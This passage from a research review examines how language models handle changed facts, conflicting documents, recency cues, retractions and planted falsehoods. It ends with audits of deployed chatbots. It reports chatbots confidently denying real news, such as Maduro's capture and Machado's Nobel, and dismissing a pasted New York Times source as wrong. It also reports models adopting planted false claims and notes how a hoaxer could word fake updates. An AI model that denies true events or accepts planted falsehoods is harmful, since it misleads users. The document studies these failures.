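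The averages do not show how many correct answers were lost in the update. On multiple-choice questions about news from after its cutoff, the larger OLMo 2 model went from wrong to right on 11.8 percent and from right to wrong on 6.0 percent, a net gain of 5.8 points. Some of these switches are probably the model guessing differently.

### Teaching a model when each answer applies

A developer who knows the old value, the new value and the date of the change can train on all three directly. Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026), in *Engram Injection*, tried this with a Qwen 2.5 model of 3 billion weights, using facts about people's preferences and relationships. They stored the facts in a small set of added weights and gave the model the current time as a list of numbers, without any dated records to read. The quantity they trained was the model's preference for the new answer at time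 $\tau$:

$$m(\tau) = \log p(\text{new} \mid q, \tau) - \log p(\text{old} \mid q, \tau)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{temp}} = \max\bigl(0,\, \mu + m(\tau_{\text{before}})\bigr) + \max\bigl(0,\, \mu - m(\tau_{\text{after}})\bigr)$$

For dates before the change, the first term penalises the model unless it prefers the old answer by at least a margin $\mu$. The second term does the same for the new answer after the change. If someone's favourite city changed from Boston to Seattle in May, the model should favour Boston for April and Seattle for June.

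The method worked well when measured by these preferences. With the clock but no margin loss, the model favoured the new value after a change in 38 percent of cases. Adding the margin loss raised this to 82 percent, though in only two runs. In a larger test that also tagged facts by the order in which they were written, the model favoured the new value after the change in 95 percent of cases and the old value before it in 99 percent.

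The method failed when the model had to write its own answers at a time it had not trained on. Siavoshian and colleagues trained the model without any questions asked five to nine days after a fact was written, then tested it at seven days. A pair counted as correct only if the model answered correctly both before and after a change, and it got none of the 62 pairs right. An ordinary copy of the model got 59 pairs right with the full dated history in its prompt, and all 62 with four retrieved records. Both comparisons used a filter that removed records written after the date in question.

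Searching only for the expected word would have counted 11 pairs as correct for the trained model, because some of its answers contained the right value alongside a contradiction or denial. The test covers one small model, invented facts and a single interval, so larger models or more varied training might do better. But it shows that a model can prefer the right answer at the times used in training without learning when each answer applies.

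As with direct editing, someone has to judge the new value before training starts. If it corrects an error, they would have to remove the term for the earlier period, because that term would teach the model that the mistaken value used to be right.

### Whether models keep track of time

A model could give newer information more weight without date labels if it could distinguish what it learned recently from what it learned earlier. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, found that training order leaves a trace in a model's activations. They trained a Llama model with 1 billion weights on six sets of facts in sequence, again using random aliases for famous people. A linear probe on the activations could distinguish aliases in the first set from those in the last with over 90 percent accuracy, including aliases the probe had not seen. After further training on this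 task, the model could identify the stage at which it had learned an alias with about 80 percent accuracy.

The trace mainly reflects when the model last trained on something. When the researchers trained the model again on one of the earlier sets, that set's position in the activations moved to the "most recent" end. Replay would therefore blur the trace, because a replayed 2024 article about Akhannouch would look recent again. Longer training on a set also made it look more recent, so a hoax with many copies might look more recent than an accurate report with few.

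After 30 further passes through all six sets mixed together, the probe was still right about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, so some of the trace survived. This shows that a model can distinguish older from newer knowledge. Because the six sets described different people and never contradicted each other, the experiment does not show whether the model uses this ability to choose between conflicting answers.

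Recognizing that an answer is out of date also requires an estimate of the current date. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured this estimate in two ways. First, they gave models phrases such as "In 2024 there" and recorded the first year for which "is" or "will" became more likely than "was" as the next word. In 13 pretrained models that had not been fine-tuned, that year was within about 10 months of the training cutoff on average. Second, they asked models directly what year it was. The answers were scattered before fine-tuning and became consistent only after it.

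Stating a different current year in the prompt changed the year the model reported in 94.6 percent of cases, but changed the year implied by its verb tense in only 1.7 percent. A model that repeats today's date correctly may therefore still write as if it were the year its training ended. It is unclear which of these years affects answers about officeholders. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, including a date in the question often recovered newer names, so factual answers may be easier to shift than verb tense.

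### Preferring newer passages in search results

Retrieval systems often use a language model to rank search results before another model reads them. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, tested whether dates alone affect this ranking. They had seven models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, rank 100 passages for each query by relevance. They then added invented publication dates, giving the top passage the oldest date (1926) and the bottom passage the newest (2025), and had the models rank the passages again. The average date of the top ten passages became up to 4.8 years more recent, and one passage moved 95 places.

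In a second test, four of the models chose between two passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. The researchers then dated the passage each model had preferred 1980 and the other 2025. This reversed an average of 25 percent of choices for Llama 3 8B, 21 percent for Llama 3 70B, 12 percent for Qwen 2.5 7B and 9 percent for Qwen 2.5 72B.

Some of these reversals may come from general instability. Choices between equally relevant passages are close, so adding almost any text might flip some of them, and in this design every flip would be counted as a preference for the newer date. In the ranking test, the newest dates started at the bottom, so random reshuffling would also have made the top results newer. A control that added meaningless text, or gave the newer date to the passage the model already preferred, would show how much of the effect is due to recency. Without such a control,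 25 percent is better read as an upper estimate for the least stable model.

Some preference for newer passages is reasonable when the question is who governs Morocco. But a 1980 encyclopedia may be just as good as a 2025 page for finding the year a war ended, and a model that ranks the encyclopedia lower because of its age makes the system easier to mislead with new pages.

### When a later date is evidence

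Suppose an older page gives one value for a fact and a page written $t$ years later gives another. The fact may have changed in between, in which case both pages can be right. If it didn't change, at least one page is wrong, and if the pages are equally reliable, it is as likely to be the newer one as the older one. Let each page be right about its own date with probability $p$, and let the fact change at rate $r$. Ignoring the small chance that the fact changed and a page was also wrong, the odds that the newer page has the current value, compared with the older one, are about

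$$1 + \frac{p}{1-p}\,\bigl(e^{rt} - 1\bigr)$$

For a fixed fact, $r$ is zero and the odds are even, so the later date is no reason to prefer the newer page. With $p = 0.95$, pages two years apart, and the same illustrative rates of change as before, the newer page about an office whose holders serve five years on average is about 10 times as likely as the older one to be right about the present. For a national capital, it is only about 1.08 times as likely, and the many other pages that name Paris would easily outweigh that difference. A single recency rule for all facts will therefore be too weak for offices or too strong for capitals.

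Newer text can still be better for fixed facts, because people discover errors. A biology textbook from 1960 was a better source for the number of human chromosomes than one from 1950. In the formula, the newer page has a higher $p$ because it has better evidence. A later date doesn't guarantee better evidence, since a new page can repeat an old mistake.

The calculation also assumes that the dates are right, but they can be wrong or misleading in several ways. Fang and colleagues note that most updates to web pages are minor, such as fixing a typo, but still reset the "last updated" date. An outdated page naming Akhannouch could therefore appear newer than the announcement of Mansouri's appointment, and a model that relied on the date might wrongly place Akhannouch back in office. Crawl dates have the same weakness. Most of the addresses in the crawls that Öncel and colleagues used had been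 visited before, and some of those pages may not have changed since the previous visit.

*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) warns that wrong dates on digitised print can also put later information into an earlier period. Even an accurate publication date may differ from the date of the events described, since newspapers also write about history and plans. Dhingra and colleagues found that only about 4 percent of the sentences in their news collection mentioned a year between 2010 and 2018, so for most of the rest the publication date only approximated the date of the events.

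Recency weighting gives the most influence to the newest text, which others have had the least time to correct. This is a reason to wait before accepting edits. Someone spreading a false update can also give it any date, and will usually choose a recent one.

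## Tests in which a document contradicts what the model remembers

If a retrieval system fetches an article that names Mansouri as prime minister, but the model would answer Akhannouch from memory, the model has to choose between them. Researchers have run many experiments on this kind of knowledge conflict, partly because adding a sentence to a prompt takes much less computation than retraining a model. How often the model follows the document depends heavily on how the researchers wrote the document and what they told the model to do with it. Few of these experiments include both genuine changes and false updates, so most measure how easily models change their answers but not whether they change them for the right documents.

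### The basic experiment

Researchers ask a model a question and record its answer. They then show it a document that gives a different answer, ask again, and count which answer wins. The usual score is the memorization ratio,

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

where $p_o$ is how often the model repeats its original answer and $p_s$ is how often it switches to the document's answer. The ratio ignores responses that match neither.

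In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) used this score on T5 models that they had fine-tuned to answer questions from a passage. A program replaced every mention of the right answer with another name. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917, but the model still answered that the country had fought Germany. Models trained on a general set of questions gave the original answer up to 20 percent of the time, and models trained on news questions did so up to 75 percent. Larger models gave the original answer more often.

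Longpre and colleagues considered this a fault because they wanted the model to report what the passage said. They found that training on altered passages almost eliminated it and also improved accuracy on a different set of questions. But the same training rewards a model for answering "Taiwan", so it would make the model more vulnerable to false updates.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, got nearly the opposite result with eight newer models. Each model answered from memory and wrote out the background knowledge behind its answer. ChatGPT then wrote a fluent passage supporting a different answer. One passage gave the capital of the Kingdom of France as Néma, a town in Mauritania, and cited the French government's website. To ensure that the original answers were reasonably firm, the researchers kept only questions on which the model gave the same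 answer after reading its own background knowledge. ChatGPT's memorization ratio was only 3.7 percent when both passages in a prompt contradicted its answer, and the other models' ratios on the same questions ranged from 1.7 to 15.8 percent.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) summarizes the disagreement by saying that Longpre's models kept their own answer 47 percent of the time, while Xie's models followed the document 96 percent of the time. The 96 percent figure matches the result for ChatGPT alone, and the 47 percent figure does not show the large difference between Longpre's two groups of models. The tests also differed in format, because the T5 models wrote their own answers and Xie's models chose from a list. The two studies' results still point in opposite directions, but the 49-point gap has no precise meaning.

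### Leftover clues and fluent text

Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to the quality of the documents. Swapping one name leaves clues to the old answer in the rest of the passage. For example, one of Xie's altered passages called London the capital of the United States and placed the Washington Monument there. A passage written from scratch doesn't have these clues.

Xie and colleagues had already tested this by giving the same models both kinds of passage. The models often kept their own answers when the researchers had only swapped a name in a passage, and usually switched when the passage was freshly written. This is the best evidence for the explanation, since the models and the type of question stayed the same. However, the fresh passages also contained invented support, such as the reference to the government's website, which may be why the models switched, rather than the absence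 of leftover clues.

Jeripity Venkata's own experiment helps separate these possibilities, although it did not compare coherent and incoherent documents directly. It used 450 questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a film. Each "document" was a single sentence that gave a randomly chosen wrong answer without reasons or a source. Five recent models adopted the wrong answer in 85 to 99 percent of cases. At least for these models, a bare assertion without invented support is therefore enough when nothing else in the prompt points to the old answer. This makes leftover clues the more likely explanation for the early results.

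The paper argues more broadly that researchers have mixed up three situations. In the first, the model is given only a document and a question. In the second, the conversation also includes the model's own answer, so the document and that answer compete. In the third, the instructions specify which one to use. The table shows how often each model adopted the false sentence. "Famous" subjects are the third with the most monthly Wikipedia views, and "obscure" subjects are the third with the fewest.

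| Model | Sentence alone | After answering, obscure subject | After answering, famous subject | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 95% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 95% | 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 95% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 64% | 43% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 85% | 54% | 51% |

The instruction made the largest difference for most models. All five gave the document's false answer every time when told to use only the document. Three of them almost always ignored the document when told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors.

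The way the model's earlier answer appeared also mattered. GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 98 percent of the time when the user only reminded it of its answer. This fell to 84 percent when the answer appeared as an earlier turn by the model and the user then said that a new source disagreed.

All five models abandoned answers about obscure subjects more readily than answers about famous ones, though the difference was tiny for Gemini. This is sensible if a model knows famous subjects better, but well-known facts can still change, such as who is prime minister of a large country. The experiment cannot show whether models allow for this, because the director of a finished film doesn't change. The number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry had no effect on how readily the models abandoned their answers, but it included edits to any part of the entry, not just the fact being tested.

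The new answers were also wrong by design, so the last column shows only half of what a developer needs to know. An instruction to rely on stored knowledge helps a model reject the claim about Lyon, but it would also make the model reject Mansouri's appointment. In signal-detection terms, the instruction makes the model more cautious, but the experiment does not show that it makes the model better at telling true claims from false ones.

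### Evidence on both sides

Search systems usually return several documents, some of which may agree with the model. When Xie and colleagues showed one passage supporting each answer, ChatGPT's memorization ratio rose to 43 percent and GPT-4's to 65 percent. A rational reader would also favour the old answer here, though Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. If two equally good passages cancel out, only the prior belief can decide between the answers. By that standard, ChatGPT's 43 percent means it gave its prior belief too little weight.

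GPT-4 kept its own answer more often when more of the passages supported it. It did so half the time with one passage for its answer and two against, and 91 percent of the time with two for and one against. In an older experiment with fine-tuned models, described in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) altered every retrieved document and found that 2 to 15 percent of answers still came from memory.

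The order of the passages affected some models' answers, although it has no bearing on which passage is correct. Llama 2 7B favoured the later passage, keeping its own answer 33 percent of the time when the supporting passage came first and 83 percent when the contradicting passage came first. ChatGPT favoured the first passage, but less strongly, and GPT-4's answers barely depended on the order. If a test always puts the new document in the same position, researchers could therefore mistake an effect of order for a response to the document's content.

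### Plausible contradictions

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) varied how plausible a document was and why the model was reading it. They first identified each model's beliefs, counting an answer only if the model gave it under several wordings and rejected the alternative. They then paired each belief with a plausible contradiction and an implausible one. For example, if a model attributed the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a boulder, the plausible contradiction attributed them to the pull of Mars's gravity, and the implausible one to a dance party.

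The clearest result came from GPT-5.2 when instructed to answer from its own knowledge. It gave its original answer 89.2 percent of the time when the passage agreed with it, 71.8 percent when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7 percent when the contradiction was plausible. The questions came from collections in which two or more answers are acceptable, so these figures don't measure resistance to falsehoods. A model that switched to the plausible answer failed to follow the instruction, but its new answer wasn't necessarily wrong.

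Stored knowledge also interfered when the instructions told models to use only the passage. GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 points lower when the passage contradicted its stored knowledge in an implausible way than when the passage agreed with that knowledge. The contradictions made little difference when the task was only to copy a sentence from the passage. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment a similar instruction worked perfectly, perhaps because stored knowledge has little effect on how a model interprets a one-sentence document.

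As in training, plausibility helps a model resist absurd claims but not believable false news. Models followed a passage more when it came with an explanation of the contradiction, which helped when they were supposed to use the passage and hurt when they weren't. Repeating the passage instead helped about as much and did less harm.

The same interference can also distort test scores, since many researchers use a language model to grade answers. On a sample of 50 answers, GPT-4o agreed with a human grader less often than two humans agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.79 against 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). It marked one answer wrong because the advice was dangerous, even though the answer matched the passage. A grader that had not learned of Mansouri's appointment might also mark the right name wrong.

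### Five reasons for disagreement

To handle a contradiction properly, a model needs to work out why the documents disagree. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes CONFLICTS, a benchmark that Google researchers built to test this. It contains 458 queries with an average of nine real search results each. Two annotators classified the type of disagreement in each set of results, which determines the desired answer, and a third reviewed their decision.

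| Type | Queries | Desired answer |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | State the answer plainly |
| Complementary information | 115 | Combine the partial answers |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Describe the debate neutrally |
| Outdated information | 62 | Give the newest value, with older ones optional |
| Misinformation | 5 | Ignore the inaccurate source |

Models were mediocre at naming the type of conflict. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right 65.3 percent of the time and the worst 53.1 percent, while always choosing "no conflict" would be right 35 percent of the time. When a query had a single right answer, the models included it about 90 percent of the time, but only 59 to 68 percent of all responses treated the disagreement in the desired way. For example, one response about how many people had visited the International Space Station presented an old count and a newer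 one as if they were conflicting claims.

Telling models the correct type raised the share of suitable responses by 24 points on average. The gain was 9 points when a model predicted the type before answering and 5.5 points when it did both in one step. Most of this improvement has little to do with updating. For Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode, providing the correct type raised the score on conflicting opinions from 36.2 to 87.9 percent, but raised the score on outdated information and misinformation together only from 74.2 to 80.3 percent, a difference of about four queries.

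CONFLICTS barely tests whether a model can tell a genuine change from a false update. Of the 67 queries in the last two categories, 62 involve outdated information, so a model that always took the newest value would have the right policy for 93 percent of them. The misinformation is also mild. In the published example, one page gives the date of a television season's final episode as its release date. Cattan and colleagues suggest that search engines already push false pages out of the top ten results. But they chose the queries for variety, so the benchmark does not measure how common misinformation is in ordinary searches. The scheme also has no separate category for corrections, so an annotator might easily label a textbook that gives humans 48 chromosomes as outdated, even though that number was never right.

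Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, built a larger benchmark with 158 cases of outdated information and 37 of misinformation. They also fine-tuned four open models to judge each document, name the type of conflict, and only then answer or decline. The models' score for declining when the documents couldn't support an answer, which combines missed refusals with needless ones, improved from at most 0.43 out of 1 to at least 0.83. This skill is useful when the only evidence for a claim is weak, but it is different from recognising which of two supported claims is false.

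### Planted falsehoods

In October 2026, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues published *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, which adds misinformation to CONFLICTS. They took 96 queries whose search results agreed and rewrote one result for each query to give a plausible wrong answer. They then asked Gemini 3.8 Flash and 11 "decision models" to classify both the altered and the original results. A decision model is a fast classifier that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. The table shows five of the systems, with $d'$ calculated from the two rates.

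| System | Altered results labelled misinformation | Original results labelled misinformation | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1% | 3.1% | 1.9 |
| Perplexity Decider v1.2 | 50.0% | 3.1% | 1.9 |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 24.0% | 1.0% | 1.6 |
| Jev 1.13 | 66.7% | 17.7% | 1.4 |
| ScaleDown Classify-1 | 7.3% | 2.1% | 0.6 |

Most systems could detect the planted falsehood to some extent, but they differed in how readily they labeled it misinformation. GPT-6 Luna and Jev 1.13 gave very different answers, yet their probabilities separated altered from original results equally well, with an AUROC of 0.81. A developer could catch more falsehoods with GPT-6 Luna by lowering the probability required for that label.

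These numbers measure how well the systems separate planted falsehoods from agreement, not from outdated information, which is the distinction that matters for updating. In the ordinary part of the benchmark, Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly labelled 69.1 percent of the 55 outdated cases in the test set. It detected disagreement in 71.9 percent of the altered results but labelled only 52.1 percent as misinformation, so it put about a fifth of them in some other category. Khatri and colleagues don't report how many of those it labelled as outdated, or how many outdated cases it labelled as misinformation.

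The design also makes falsehoods easier to spot than during breaking news. Each altered set has one false page among several that agree with each other, so a system can do well by distrusting whichever page disagrees with the rest. On the day Mansouri was appointed, that page might have been the only correct one. A fairer test would include queries in which one new page reports a real change and the rest are out of date.

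Publication dates could help with such cases, but the systems hardly used them. Removing the dates, or telling the systems how recent each page was, didn't significantly change accuracy in any of the 22 tests on the decision models. This is surprising because invented dates can alter how language models rank passages. Khatri and colleagues think the systems recognise outdated pages by their content, including phrases such as "former" and "as of". If so, a hoaxer could make a false update look like a genuine change by calling Akhannouch the former prime minister.

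The follow-up also leaves some doubt about whether predicting the type of conflict helps. Predicted types raised the share of suitable responses from 87.9 to 91.6 percent when Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers, but there was no improvement when Gemini 3.8 Flash graded the same answers. Supplying the correct type helped under both graders. With the first grader, it raised the score on outdated information from 72.7 to 87.3 percent, so a reliable way to identify a genuine change would probably be useful.

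### Official sources against repetition

A reader can also use the source of each claim to settle a disagreement. Schuster and colleagues tested this with 13 open models and invented people, places and organisations, about which the models could have no stored knowledge. Each prompt contained two tables that differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality. The researchers attributed the tables to invented government agencies, newspapers, individuals or social media accounts and measured

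$$SP = P(A \mid C') - P(A \mid C)$$

where $C$ is the prompt without sources, $C'$ is the same prompt with sources, and $A$ is one of the two answers. If naming the sources raises the probability of $A$ from 0.50 to 0.60, the preference for the source of $A$ is 0.10, or 10 points.

All 13 models preferred a claim with a source to one without. Eleven ranked government agencies and newspapers above individuals and social media accounts. They also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. Most models rarely took the option of declining to answer, although they had no way to know which table was right. Because the experiment had no right answer, it cannot show whether favouring these sources makes models more accurate.

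Repetition easily overrode these preferences. The researchers set one table from a government agency against a true or false detail from social media, and presented that same detail in three ways.

| Social media evidence | Average shift from the original preference |
|---|---|
| One table, attributed to two accounts | 6 points |
| Two identical tables, attributed to one account | 30 points |
| Two identical tables, attributed to two accounts | 34 points |

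In the last two arrangements, every model came to prefer social media. A second account mattered little unless the table itself appeared twice, while a second copy from the same account mattered a great deal. This is close to the reverse of the Bayesian calculation, in which an exact copy adds nothing and an independent second source can add a lot. (Two accounts posting identical tables may not be independent, so a small effect in the first row is reasonable.)

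Warning the models not to be influenced by repetition helped, but usually did not restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained a copy of Gemma 3 4B so that, when one table appeared twice, it gave the same probabilities as the original model gave when each table appeared once. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this reduced the effect of repetition from 33.2 to 7.2 points when government and social media sources conflicted. The training had used only newspapers and individuals, so the improvement carried over to new kinds of source. It has not been shown to carry over to paraphrases, which are how most hoaxes spread.

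Preferring official sources helps only if the attribution is reliable, as with source labels in training. The models in this experiment treated a table as coming from a "Civil Registry" because it was labeled that way in the prompt.

### Withdrawn evidence

Sources sometimes retract their reports. Suppose a model has read about Mansouri's appointment in a newspaper and in the palace's announcement, and the newspaper then withdraws its article. The model should still name Mansouri, because the announcement supports the claim on its own. If the newspaper were the only source, the model should go back to its earlier view.

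*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, a November study by Park, Lim and Choi (2026), tested both situations in ten open models. In the simplest task, a model must pick whichever of three candidates has priority or, if none does, the one with the highest score. The researchers give candidate B priority and then withdraw it. In half the cases B also has the highest score, so the right answer is still B.

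All the models chose correctly at first. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1 percent of the time when the answer should change but only 46.7 percent when it should stay the same. They often discarded the conclusion along with the evidence. The models differed widely when the answer should stay the same, with Qwen3 14B keeping the right answer in 17 percent of cases and Llama 3.1 8B in 91 percent. Letting models reason briefly before answering raised the average from 46.7 to 74.5 percent.

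Models showed the same weakness on two sets of logic problems, though their initial answers there were often wrong too. In a fourth task, which involved tracking changes over time, they did slightly worse when the answer should change than when it should stay the same. Telling models to review the remaining evidence improved their accuracy at keeping justified answers by only 3.2 points on average. Fine-tuning on the candidate task raised that accuracy by 44.5 points on the same task but by 2 to 6 points on the others, so the models probably learned something specific to the task.

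A test that included only withdrawals that should change the answer would have made these models look very good. In a retrieval system, a correction to a minor report could make the model drop a fact that better sources still support. Someone could exploit this to discredit a true report by publishing a weak version of it and then retracting it.

### From reading to training

These results apply most directly to retrieval and are a less certain guide to continual pretraining. Models accept plausible claims and repeated claims more often in both settings, but sources and warnings seem to matter more when the document is in the prompt. Naming a government agency as the source or telling a model to distrust a document changed its answers, whereas famous institutions and disclaimers in Slocum's training documents had little effect on whether models accepted plausible falsehoods. One likely reason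 is that a model can use a warning in its prompt when it chooses an answer, while next-word training rewards it for predicting the false text with or without a warning.

One sentence in a prompt was usually enough to change a recent model's answer, while Slocum's models typically needed thousands of training documents. So a model that often accepts false statements in its prompt won't necessarily learn a falsehood from one stray page in its training data. But a falsehood learned in training can appear in any later answer, while a false page in a prompt affects only that conversation.

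No one has yet compared how the same models handle the same conflicts in a prompt and in training. Schuster's invented entities would suit this comparison because the models start with no knowledge of them. Researchers could give one copy of a model the government's table and the social media table in a prompt, and train another copy on both tables as separate documents. By varying how often each table appears, they could measure how much repetition it takes to outweigh the better source in each setting. To study updating, they would also have to teach the model an initial value. The official source would then report a genuine change in some cases, and the social media account would invent one in others.

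## How deployed chatbots handle breaking news and planted falsehoods

A deployed chatbot combines a language model with a search tool and an automatic method for determining which questions need a search. In most knowledge-conflict experiments, researchers choose the documents a model reads, but a deployed chatbot may not search at all, and when it does, a search engine selects the documents. Journalists and fact-checkers have caught these products both rejecting true news as misinformation and repeating hoaxes as fact.

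### True news rejected as false

US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. A little before 9 a.m. Eastern time that day, WIRED asked the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the search service Perplexity, why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured him. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes the two wrong answers. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen", stated that Maduro was still in power, and attributed the confusion to sensational headlines and social media misinformation. Perplexity also rejected the premise and suggested that such claims probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

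Gary Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Gemini got the news right. It was only hours old, so they must have found it by searching. Accurate reports were therefore available that morning, and the other two services either did not look for them or did not use them.

Old training data explains part of the failure. The version of ChatGPT that WIRED used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, so its stored knowledge had Maduro in office. But when the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, the chatbot found the right answer on the web. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. The center's article in CJR, *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), therefore attributes the failure to inconsistent decisions about when to search. Searching takes time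 and computing power, so most companies don't have their chatbots search for every question, and they don't disclose how the chatbots choose.

The retest shows that old training data wasn't the only cause, but it is weaker evidence of what else was. There was much more coverage to find by 5 January, and OpenAI may have changed something. Marcus got correct answers from ChatGPT within a couple of hours of WIRED's test and assumed that OpenAI had patched the problem, though he gives no direct evidence of this. ChatGPT could also have produced the same mix of wrong and correct answers by searching on some attempts and not on others. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have had to ask the question many times that morning and record which answers involved a search.

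The evidence for Perplexity is more direct. A spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, told WIRED that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". The Tow Center takes this to mean that the system spent less computing power on the question and may have answered from old data. Perplexity has not explained what triggered the flag. If the unlikely-sounding premise contributed, the system would be failing to use fresh information on the questions where it matters most, since startling news and hoaxes look alike before anyone checks.

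Even without a search, the chatbots had no good reason to deny the capture. A model's stored knowledge contains nothing about events after its cutoff, whether or not they happened, so the lack of any record of the capture was not evidence against it. The chatbots could also reasonably have had some doubt that Maduro was still president. At the illustrative rate of 0.2 changes per year, there is a 22 percent chance that an office has a new holder 15 months after the cutoff. Maduro had been in power since 2013 and was perhaps less likely than that to have been replaced, but the models' stored knowledge supported only the claim that he was president at the cutoff.

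WIRED called the wrong answers expected behaviour for models with a knowledge cutoff. The Tow Center calls them a product defect, because the companies advertise live search as the way around the cutoff. The center seems right about the product, since users can't see whether the chatbot searched, and the wrong answers described users as misled.

Giving a chatbot a reliable source doesn't always correct it. In *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?*, Brian Earp (2026) describes asking ChatGPT 5.2 on 6 January 2026 why the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado had received the Nobel Peace Prize, which she had won three months earlier. ChatGPT replied that she had not won it and that he was probably thinking of the European Parliament's Sakharov Prize. When Earp pasted in a sentence about her Nobel from a New York Times article, ChatGPT called the sentence factually wrong, suggested that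 the newspaper had mixed up the two prizes, and recommended a correction.

In knowledge-conflict experiments, recent models tend to do the opposite and adopt even an unsupported false sentence. One difference is that Machado had won the Sakharov Prize in 2024, so the model could plausibly explain the newspaper's statement as a mistake. Earp's exchange is a single conversation, and people are more likely to publish conversations that go wrong, so it doesn't show how common such denials are.

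### Fake pictures and mislabelled videos

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has mostly found the opposite error. In February 2026 its reporters began asking chatbots about the claims they were checking, using neutrally worded questions that a reader might ask. They put each question to Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models shortly before publishing their own article and again afterwards. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before the articles appeared and six after.

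Each of the 33 earlier entries covers one claim and may involve several models. Grok appears in 23 of them, ChatGPT in nine, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Gemini model in the test, in seven. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so these counts can't be converted into error rates.

Pictures and videos account for 27 of the 33 entries. Three models accepted an AI-generated picture of a damaged aeroplane window as real, and two said a fire near Glasgow's main station was in Tel Aviv. Most of these falsehoods invent or relocate an event without replacing an established value, so they are not false updates in the strict sense. They are closer to the invented events after the cutoff that models readily accept in training. Models were also sometimes too sceptical. For example, Grok wrongly stated that the party Reform UK had not said it would keep free prescriptions in Wales.

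In the second round of questions, after Full Fact had published its article, every model that had accepted the aeroplane picture as real corrected itself. Other corrections cited Full Fact's work, which suggests that the models found it by searching. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear how many answers would have changed anyway. Two Gemini models still described a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real. Grok withdrew a false quotation that it had attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then answered that he was not the mayor. This was true before he took office in January 2026, so Grok may have given an outdated answer while correcting a different error.

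The companies objected that Full Fact had used their developer interfaces, which can behave differently from the consumer products. OpenAI also said that the questions linked to social media posts instead of including the pictures, so a model may not have been able to examine them. Google said that some of the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website consistently debunked the claims in a retest. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, when fact checks were already available. We therefore can't tell from the retest how the website would have answered in the first hours, before those fact checks were available.

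### Audits that contain only falsehoods

Chatbots may do better with well-known propaganda in text. In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources and regularly audits chatbots, tested chatbots and AI-written search summaries on state-backed falsehoods. The chatbots mostly did well, and the summaries did worse. NewsGuard's own audits have found higher failure rates, but they used different claims and did not all count failures the same way.

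The first two rows of the table come from NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), and the third comes from NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). Lin and Blachez (2026) compare languages in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* and compare Western with Chinese chatbots in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*.

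| Published or tested | Chatbots | False claims about | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Leading tools | Topics in the news | 18% |
| August 2025 | 10 leading tools | Topics in the news | 35% |
| January 2026 | 11 leading tools | Topics in the news | Over 28% |
| July 2026 | 11 leading tools, in English | China | 24% |
| July 2026 | The same tools, in Mandarin | China | 33% |
| August 2026 | 10 Western chatbots | China | 24% |
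| August 2026 | 7 Chinese chatbots | China | 53% |

In the last two rows, a chatbot failed if it did not debunk the claim, so refusing to answer counted as a failure. Lin and Blachez attribute the gap between Chinese and Western chatbots mainly to refusals on topics that the Chinese government considers sensitive. The 53 percent therefore doesn't mean that Chinese chatbots repeated the false claims more than half the time.

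The apparent rise and fall between 2024 and 2026 is also uncertain. The January 2026 audit used only ten claims. If each of the 11 chatbots gave one answer per claim and their errors were independent, a failure rate of 28 percent would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points. If the chatbots all failed on the same claims, the standard error would be 14 points. The true standard error is probably between these values, because many chatbots search the same web. Each audit also uses claims that are circulating at the time, so the failure rate may change because the claims became harder or easier to debunk.

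These audits test chatbots only on false claims, so a chatbot that denied every dramatic event it was asked about would get a perfect score, even though it would also have denied real events such as Maduro's capture.

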